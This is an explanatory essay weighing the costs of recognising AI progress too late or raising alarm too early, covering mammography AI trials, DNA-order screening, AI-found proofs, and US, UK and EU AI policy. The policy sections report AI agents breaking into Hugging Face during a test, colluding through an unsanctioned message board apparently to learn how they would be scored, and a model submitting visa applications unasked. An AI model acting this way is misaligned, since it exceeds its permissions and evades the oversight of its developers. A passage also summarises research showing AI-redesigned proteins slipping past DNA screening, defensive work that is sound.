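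The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for both suggestions as "very low". That seems too low given a randomised trial of 106,000 women, so the rating probably predates the trial's final results. The guidelines also don't quite address the Swedish method, which keeps a second reader for high-risk images. The *Public consultations* page of the Commission's research centre, the JRC, shows that the plan for a new review of AI in breast screening was open for comment until 16 June 2026, so new advice could be some way off. If programmes delay using AI in the meantime only because of the old rating, that part of the delay produces no evidence.

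### Britain's second trial

Britain decided to run its own trial, called EDITH. The Department of Health and Social Care's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced it on 4 February 2025, with £11 million of public money. The first screening centre, in Cambridgeshire, started almost 22 months later, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported at the time that the trial would involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

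Disbelief can't explain those 22 months. The government's announcement said the technology let one specialist do the work of two "safely and efficiently", which was more than the evidence supported at the time. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), shows that the trial received ethics approval only in November 2025 and planned to enrol its first women in May 2026. It missed that date by more than six months.

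EDITH has three groups. One gets the usual two human readers. In another, AI replaces the second reader, and in the third it sorts the images by risk, as in Sweden. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women, a threshold they took from the Swedish results, with no more than two extra women per 1,000 called back for tests. Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, and the final analysis requires three more years of follow-up, so full results on interval cancers won't come before late 2031.

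The British programme screens about 2.1 million women a year. If AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened, each year without it means screening misses about 2,100 cancers it could have found. The department credits the whole programme with preventing around 1,300 deaths a year. If AI made it a tenth more effective at preventing deaths, which is a guess, a year's delay would mean about 130 more deaths.

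There are still decent reasons for a second trial. Britain screens women only every three years and generally from 50, whereas Sweden starts at 40 and screens more often, so the cancers left to find differ between the two countries. EDITH will also compare AI products from several companies and check whether they work equally well for women of different ethnic groups. The trial is also a form of adoption for about two-thirds of its participants, some 440,000 women, who will have AI involved in their screening while it runs.

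A better case for adopting AI sooner concerns the women outside the EDITH trial. Britain could introduce AI in ordinary breast screening now, monitor the results closely and withdraw it if interval cancers rose. Whether that would be wise depends on how much British practice differs from Swedish practice, and on whether the hospitals have the staff and computer systems to do it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

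### AlphaFold and orders for DNA

Structural biologists had no comparable wait and lost very little to late recognition. AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI company DeepMind, won a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. When the organisers announced the results in November 2020, they declared the problem largely solved for single proteins. DeepMind released the program the following summer, and in 2024 two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

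Governments, by contrast, still had no binding rule on the biological risks of such tools five years later, according to the regulatory count described earlier. But it isn't obvious that an earlier rule on AlphaFold would have helped. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from a sequence the user already has. The better-documented risk comes from later tools that design new sequences, so a law written in 2021 might well have covered the wrong program.

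A rule would be more useful if it covered the sale of synthetic DNA. Laboratories that want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from a supplier, and many suppliers screen orders by comparing them with known toxins and germs. This works if a dangerous order resembles one of them. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its effect, stays much the same.

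*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, describes how Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this screening. They used AI to generate tens of thousands of altered versions of proteins of concern and ran them through the screening programs that DNA suppliers use. The programs missed many of them, and the lowest detection rate was 23%. The researchers told the suppliers and the programs' developers before publishing, and worked with them on updates. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

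In this case, scientists took a capability seriously and built a countermeasure without waiting for a law. But the countermeasure, a software update, protects only the suppliers that screen, and in most countries screening is voluntary.

In April 2024 the White House published a framework that would require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, starting a year later. On 5 May 2025, days after the requirement was due to start, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a replacement. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for screening requirements in July, so officials evidently accepted that there was a risk, and the lapse looks like a failure to finish the work.

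Keeping the framework would have closed only part of the gap, because it applied to people who spend federal research money, and they are not the most likely attackers. It might still have pushed more suppliers to screen, because American universities and institutes are large customers. The European Commission went further in December 2025 by proposing a law that would require suppliers to screen, but the proposal is not binding until Parliament and the member states agree to it. The harm from the delay so far is exposure to a risk, which is real but much harder to measure than the harm from a missed cancer.

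### The surprise in mathematics

In July 2025, Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast for mathematics as fantasy, and most specialists would have agreed with him about the timing. They got another reason for doubt that October, when an OpenAI executive announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had only found solutions in published papers he hadn't known about, and the executive deleted the post.

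Some doubters, including Todd, had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in the FrontierMath test, and having the new ideas that open problems demand. The distinction was sensible, but the gap turned out to be small in 2026. Todd writes that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

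On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that further computer checks confirmed both the original and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

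Formal recognition therefore took about a day. A few years earlier, referees might have spent years checking a proof this important, and with good reason, since mathematicians have announced many false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean let sceptics verify this one without trusting Anthropic. Any Millennium Prize will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to be published and then waits at least two years for mathematicians to accept it, but anyone can use the result in the meantime.

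Suppose a doctoral student began a four-year thesis in 2025 on a problem that AI solved in 2026. The student may have lost a year's work, but believing earlier that AI would soon solve famous problems might not have prevented this, because the student still wouldn't have known which ones to avoid. Earlier belief would more likely have helped with decisions that don't depend on the particular problem. Universities could have taught more students to use Lean, funders could have shifted money from searching for proofs to explaining them, and journals could have worked out what referees should do when a computer has already checked that a proof is correct but few people understand it.

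No reliable estimate exists for any of these losses. The damage may be small, since a mathematician can start using a new proof as soon as it appears. But doctorates and many grants last years, so the lack of an obvious crisis by December 2026 is weak evidence that the surprise did little damage.

Doubts about AI were also easier to test in mathematics than in medicine. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians including Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, published ten research questions whose answers they had found but not released. They gave AI systems about a week before revealing the answers, and the systems solved several. This test took few resources and was a far more useful response to a bold forecast than calling it a fantasy. The director of a screening programme with the same doubts cannot test them as quickly, because interval cancers take years to appear. Taking six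 years to get from Google's first results to a final trial was therefore slow but defensible. A mathematician who still dismissed AI in March 2026 without having tried it had much less excuse.

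## Would earlier recognition have changed what governments did?

Earlier recognition would probably have given governments more people able to test AI models, but not many more laws. The best evidence comes from the United States. Some officials there doubted AI's progress, especially in 2025, but many who accepted it opposed new rules anyway. By late 2026 hardly anyone in the Washington debate doubted that AI agents could hack, yet Congress had passed no law to govern the most capable models.

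### SB 1047 and the executive order

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, pay for an annual outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

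In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous in some uses. He asked experts for advice, which they gave in the report by Bommasani and colleagues. A year after the veto he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not require audits.

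Doubt did play some part, because several well-known AI researchers called the dangers hypothetical. That was reasonable in 2024, when models were still poor at finding software flaws by themselves. The legislature was therefore voting on a forecast, and doubting a forecast isn't the same as recognising an advance too late. The veto may still have done some harm, because under SB 1047 an outside auditor might already have been working at OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But an auditor who only compared OpenAI's conduct with its own safety plan could easily have missed the problem.

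The closest federal equivalent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to revoke this one on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

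That was a political choice, and it didn't depend on thinking AI was weak. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, formally titled *Winning the Race*, the US administration told officials to test advanced models for national security risks. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI until August 2025, gave some idea of the hostility to the earlier approach in an interview quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. His impression of the Biden years was that people worried about catastrophes had been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to put a political agenda into AI systems.

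### Leicht's two arguments

The policy researcher Anton Leicht explains failures like these without appealing to disbelief. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that the policy window after ChatGPT, the limited period in which public attention made new rules politically possible, was too small for everything safety advocates tried to pass. Rules against future dangers bring paperwork and costs immediately, while their benefits come later and may never be visible. They also create lasting opponents. Many critics of SB 1047 stayed hostile even after its supporters made real concessions, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and knew which attacks worked.

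If Leicht is right, recognising AI's abilities in 2020 would not have helped much with legislation, because advocates would have faced the same opponents with less evidence and a less interested public. Leicht admits that the argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, with no medium-sized harms beforehand to win people over.

He thinks advocates should have concentrated on building institutions, because government bodies that test AI had met little resistance. Earlier recognition probably would have made a difference here. The British government acknowledged the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2021, but it set up no body to test advanced models until 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. That body, now the AI Security Institute, produced the best independent evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Britain could have started two years earlier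 with little political difficulty. The staff would have had weaker models to practise on, and OpenAI might have refused them access, but they would have had two more years to work out how to test advanced models.

Leicht's other argument concerns people who expect a frightening event to make their proposals possible. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives several reasons not to rely on one:

- Near misses seldom make national headlines.
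- Investigators may take so long to establish that AI was behind a cyberattack or an epidemic that the public has moved on by then.
- The event that does get attention may be the wrong one, such as a damaging deepfake, and bring in rules that do nothing about larger dangers.
- The first such event fixes the political sides and the draft laws, so later ones change less.

He compares this to France in the 1930s, which responded to German rearmament by working harder on the Maginot Line, but the German army went around it in 1940.

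### What insiders knew and officials did not

Governments were only partly aware of AI's progress, because the people who understood AI best were often not the ones making decisions. In September 2024 Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until the previous November, told a Senate subcommittee that the largest gap between AI companies and policy circles concerned AGI. Policy people often treated it as "a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", she said, while many of the companies' scientists thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three (Toner 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). The researchers who built ChatGPT saw it as one step in work they had been doing for years, though it might have looked like a one-off leap to outsiders.

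Toner called a policy of "wait and see" totally inadequate and recommended measures she thought would be useful however fast AI progressed. These included outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and a statute to make permanent the reporting rules the government was then developing under Biden's order.

Her testimony is good evidence of a gap in belief, but weaker evidence that closing it would have changed the law. Toner praised the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, for a framework for AI legislation they had already written together. Two years later Hawley was running his own hearing on OpenAI's agents, and Congress still hadn't passed anything like that framework. Two convinced senators can't pass a bill without their colleagues and party leaders, and nobody knows how many of those would have voted differently if they had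 shared Toner's view of AI's progress. The reporting statute was especially unlikely to pass, because Republicans controlled the House and had promised to repeal the order it would have preserved.

### The launch of GPT-5

The clearest sign of disbelief among people with power came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. At launch, the system that chose which model answered each question broke down, and users disliked the tight limits and the model's new personality. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Meta's François Fleuret, who saw a plateau, and Gary Marcus, who wrote of "diminishing returns". David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the world might be in the "best case scenario for AI", because the leading models were clustering around similar scores. He called apocalyptic predictions of job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

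But GPT-5 was poor evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more computing power for GPT-3 than for GPT-2, and roughly 100 times more again for GPT-4, but made no such increase for GPT-5. Even so, GPT-5 was on the exponential trend in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. The publication Transformer feared that the launch would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the forces behind the overreaction to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 now threatened to convince Washington that progress had stalled.

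It is hard to find a decision that the GPT-5 launch changed. The administration had published its Action Plan two weeks earlier, and its allies in Congress had tried that spring to stop states from regulating AI, so Sacks got a new argument for a position he already held. Newsom still signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after the launch. The warnings about complacency were predictions made within days of the launch. GPT-5 may have made officials slower to hire experts or draw up plans. There is no good evidence that it did, though such delays would leave little public trace.

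### Barnett's forecast

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that society would give AI roughly the attention and diligence it deserved. Many stories about AI risk assumed the opposite, including one he criticised in which an AI hacks a large computer cluster and the public forgets about it within days. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British summit on AI safety and the hearings in Congress, all of which came while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to become stricter as AI became more powerful, and gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 to test the strongest models for deception. He worried more about hasty, badly designed regulation than about a lack of regulation.

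Barnett was right about the attention, since politicians were still holding hearings months after something like the story's hack happened in 2026. He has been less right about American rules so far. The order he cited lasted under 15 months, and the problem in Washington has been too little binding regulation rather than too much of the wrong kind. His forecast fits the EU and California better, and it has eight years left to run.

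### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

The White House had started to act on evidence of AI's hacking ability before the break-in. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that, within about a month of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, officials asked the company not to give more organisations access to it. They seem to have feared that its abilities would reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. No law let them block a release. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The same administration was trying to defeat AI bills in Republican states such as Florida and Utah, so believing in the capability had not made it any keener on legislation.

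Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

Members of Congress responded with letters. In August, 51 House Democrats called for hearings and signed one letter to OpenAI and another to Anthropic, whose agents had also got into other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, senators of both parties sent OpenAI their own questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). Senator Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings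 that AI could threaten human existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

At his hearing on 30 September, Hawley suggested that AI developers should have to pay for the damage their systems cause. Sam Altman had declined to testify. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. The objection about China makes sense only to someone who thinks AI is powerful, because a senator who thought it overhyped would have less reason to care who was ahead.

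The White House had offered its own answer the day before the hearing. Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

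The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned about safety months before the break-ins and that executives had dismissed the warnings. If the report is correct, some staff had seen the danger, and OpenAI failed in how it responded to them.

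The administration's new AI task force soon took its first action after another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and had 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents, but the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

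On 3 December the task force and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have one meet by the same date, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory from the start of 2026.

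Signing an accord like this one a year or two earlier might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already promised the Biden White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's test systems might have done more good, if the company had acted on the auditor's findings.

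### Evidence, harm and elections

The House Oversight Committee held its own hearing on 2 December, a month after midterm elections in which voters' anger about AI was prominent. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January. Two Democrats and a Republican had already published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.

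Johnson quotes critics of new rules, but none of them doubted what the agents could do. Republican Eric Burlison first wanted to know where existing laws fell short, and asked what use a regulation would be if Congress took two or three years to write it and the technology had changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said people had designed the tests and issued the agents' credentials, so existing law could hold those people responsible. That law has at least one gap, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and in many of these cases nobody had asked the agents to break in anywhere. Burlison's worry about speed is reasonable, but it could equally be a reason to start early and write rules that officials can revise.

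Evidence, harm and elections seem to have changed policy in different ways. The evidence about Mythos led to a quick, informal request without legal backing. Harm led to the letters, the hearings and the accord, whose clause about unintended hacking closely matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The elections may matter most for binding law, since they decide who can investigate companies and pass bills, but it's too early to tell. Their effect is also hard to separate from that of the harm, because Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote and may have wanted to reassure voters or head off stricter rules as much as to prevent another break-in.

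Leicht's warnings about wake-up calls were only partly right in this case. The incidents got plenty of attention although nobody had died, and the public learned quickly that AI was responsible. The speed was partly luck, because the developers ran the agents, had the records and disclosed what had happened. An attack by criminals might take much longer to trace. Leicht was more accurate about narrow responses. Much of the debate has been about agents that hack, although the accord's controls also cover biological and chemical threats.

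### How much of the delay was disbelief?

Disbelief at the top of government could have been the obstacle to outside audits for at most about 15 months, or a little over 60% of the delay. Toner recommended the audits to the Senate in September 2024, and the companies agreed to them in the accord 24 months later. Biden was president for the first four of those months, and his administration took the risks seriously. By the last five, the Trump White House had accepted AI's hacking ability at least well enough to restrict Mythos.

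The real share is probably much lower. Sacks's remarks show some disbelief in that period, but the administration also opposed regulation because it wanted to beat China and disliked Biden's approach, and it went on opposing regulation after Mythos. A fair guess is that disbelief explains a quarter to a third of the delay in voluntary measures like the accord. It probably explains more of the delay in building government testing teams, which fewer people opposed, and the British case supports that.

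So far, late recognition seems to explain almost none of the delay in binding federal law, because Congress still has not passed any even though most doubt about AI's abilities has gone. But less than five months passed between the break-in and the House hearing, which is very little time for Congress. If the new Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act in 2027, it will seem more likely that earlier recognition would have led to an earlier law, although voters' anger would also have contributed.

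## What has premature alarm cost?

Premature alarm about AI seems to have done little direct damage so far, mainly because few people acted on the most ambitious warnings. No company stopped training models in 2023, and OpenAI held back GPT-2 for less than nine months. The evidence is better for some smaller harms, such as a hasty law against election fakes and the money European companies spent on rules that had not been fully explained. Alarm may also have made people trust later warnings less, but nobody seems to have measured this.

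The counterfactual test also applies to alarms. An alarm did harm only if it left people worse off, either by changing what they did or by making them ignore a later warning. The reason the predicted harm failed to appear also matters. The warning may have been wrong, or right but years early, or people may have listened and prevented the harm.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a news story or an essay for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth of the size because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse and fakes, and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to allow time for discussion.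 Many headlines reduced this to a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

OpenAI released two larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August, while outside partners studied how people might misuse them. On 5 November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, demonstrated one striking misuse by having GPT-2 write about a thousand public comments on an Idaho health proposal, more than half of the total. He then told officials what he had done.

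The staged release probably didn't prevent much misuse. In August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size model, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing time from Google. Anyone could download it, and no wave of fakes followed.

The direct cost was also small. Some researchers had to wait for the full model, and others spent time and computing power copying it.

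The effect on how researchers share their work was limited too. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, conducted from 2019 to 2021, and reports minor successes, slow progress and considerable resistance. AI researchers normally put their models online so that others can check the results, and their careers depend on publishing. Shevlane writes that models therefore travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", treated as scientific findings rather than as hazardous machines. Holding a model back also works only if everyone else who can build it does the same.

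Shevlane also followed two later attempts to control the risks. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let developers use it through an interface, so it could cut off anyone who abused the model. GPT-2 was not the only reason for the interface, which also let OpenAI charge for access. Conferences began asking authors to consider the harm their work might do.

### Clark's second thoughts

*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and had since moved to Anthropic. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI's risks would eventually come true, but said forecasters had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He compared this to a saying among traders that the market can stay irrational longer than they can stay solvent. A trader who bets on a crash two years too soon may be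 bankrupt when it comes, and someone who campaigns for a law too soon can likewise run out of credibility and allies.

GPT-2 fits this description fairly well. By the end of 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found more than 600 sites publishing AI-written articles with little human oversight. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, though the models hadn't helped any of them gain much of an audience. The harms OpenAI described in 2019 did arrive, but about four or five years later, from better models and on a modest scale.

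Clark also argued that advocates should be extremely cautious about granting governments powers, because governments rarely give them back. "Policy is a ratchet," he wrote. He had been an early supporter of regulating the training of large models, but now increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, restrict large open-source models or pause AI development worldwide. He also warned that advocates who ask for too much create and equip their own opposition. He still stood by the GPT-2 announcement's advice that governments should track AI's abilities and effects more systematically.

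Anthropic would have to follow many of the rules that Clark now doubts, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he was criticising his own earlier views, and the record on timing supports him. His advice may still be hard to follow. He later observed in *Import AI 410* that many people go into AI policy because they are convinced that badly managed AI could end the world. Someone who believes that will be reluctant to wait for a better moment.

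### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No major company paused training, and no government required it to.

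The letter asked whether people should risk a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. It gave no dates, so nobody can score it like a forecast. None of these things happened in the six months the pause would have covered, and no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in that time. A small example of lost control came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On that evidence, the letter was about three years early, at least on loss of control.

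A real pause would have set AI developers back, though it is hard to say how far. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company might have lost little. Google was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and would have lost more.

The benefit is also doubtful. The models of 2023 were poor at finding software flaws on their own, so researchers could not have used them to study what went wrong in 2026. But researchers could have worked out how to run outside audits, which the largest companies accepted only in the accord of September 2026.

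Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the "stochastic parrots" paper replied that the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Political scientists at the University of Zurich later tested part of this claim in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw headlines about AI catastrophes, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not make them worry less about bias or disinformation. According to SciTechDaily, people took these present problems much more seriously than distant threats. The experiments did not test whether the letter led legislators, who have limited time, to neglect present harms.

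### AI fakes and the elections of 2024

Countries with around half the world's population held elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. Eric Schmidt had predicted that the American elections would be "a mess" because social media companies weren't protecting people from AI fakes. In January the World Economic Forum's survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. Later that month thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

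Later evidence mostly contradicts the prediction that fakes would swing elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that any of it changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from a WIRED database. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

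These counts can't rule out small effects in close races, or fakes that spread in private messages. Serious manipulation may also have relied on methods other than fakes. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that December after reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok, and the allegations were mainly about networks of accounts and undisclosed funding.

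The alarm did lead to action, and some of it went badly. By the end of 2024, about 20 American states had laws on election deepfakes. California's, passed that September, took effect immediately and let people sue over deceptive election content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged it. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025 for violating free speech. The legislature might have written a narrower law if it had been less worried about the November election.

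Fear of fakes can also help politicians dismiss genuine evidence. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was made by AI. He might have found another excuse, but years of warnings about deepfakes had made this one easier to believe.

### Did Europe regulate too early?

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, which appears to suggest that it acted too soon. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed most of these duties by 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. Its preamble says the burden of compliance had turned out "heavier than expected". Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

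According to the preamble, the burden comes from missing preparations. The Act relies on technical standards to explain how a company can show that its system meets the requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) records that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company selling recruitment software therefore faced a deadline without knowing exactly what would meet the requirements or, in some countries, which authority would decide whether it had met them.

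Nobody knows how much this cost. The Commission's staff admitted that they had no reliable figures, because most of the Act did not yet apply. They originally estimated that a company with a high-risk system would pay up to about €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early, 20% thought that a lack of standards would raise their costs by at least 80%, which would turn €10,000 into €18,000 or more. But only 44 companies replied, and the published percentages imply that just 15 or 30 answered this question, so the 20% was three or six companies. Any company that wanted a delay also had a reason to give a high figure.

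The evidence is slightly better for one duty that did apply early. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, however low the risk of the systems they used. More than half of those who answered in the same survey said that uncertainty about this duty had cost them extra, even though they were already training their staff. Legislators have since softened the duty, so companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. This is probably the Act's clearest case of a duty that imposed costs before anyone had shown it was needed, though most of the companies that gave a figure put the cost at no more than €50,000 a year.

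The high-risk duties came after the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. In January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using an automated risk score. Decisions about public benefits are on the high-risk list, so the delay leaves people without a protection that some needed before the law existed, although data protection law still covers part of the problem.

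The timing of the delay created another cost. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that their competitors could now put off. Consumer groups and other campaigners had warned the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance, and the delay may indeed have made the next deadline less credible. The promised savings are also uncertain. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the estimates for the wider package of digital reforms "overly simplistic and one-sided".

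These events don't fit Clark's ratchet very well. The EU postponed its rules before they applied, a new American president revoked Biden's order after 15 months, and Italy's regulator and New York's schools both withdrew their restrictions on ChatGPT within months. But governments gave up specific rules more readily than they gave up institutions. The EU regulation that delayed the high-risk duties also strengthened the AI Office's powers and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Clark's claim seems too strong for individual AI rules, and it is too soon to tell whether it holds for regulators.

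### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and the length of advance warning. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed an expected 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

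That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and could not tell whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), telephoned 804 people within a month of a tornado or a warning near their homes and asked how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions, but the correlation was very weak. Most respondents also thought that false alarms were rare, and their impressions barely matched their county's record. It isn't clear how false alarms could discourage people from acting if they hardly noticed them, so something else about these counties may explain part of the result.

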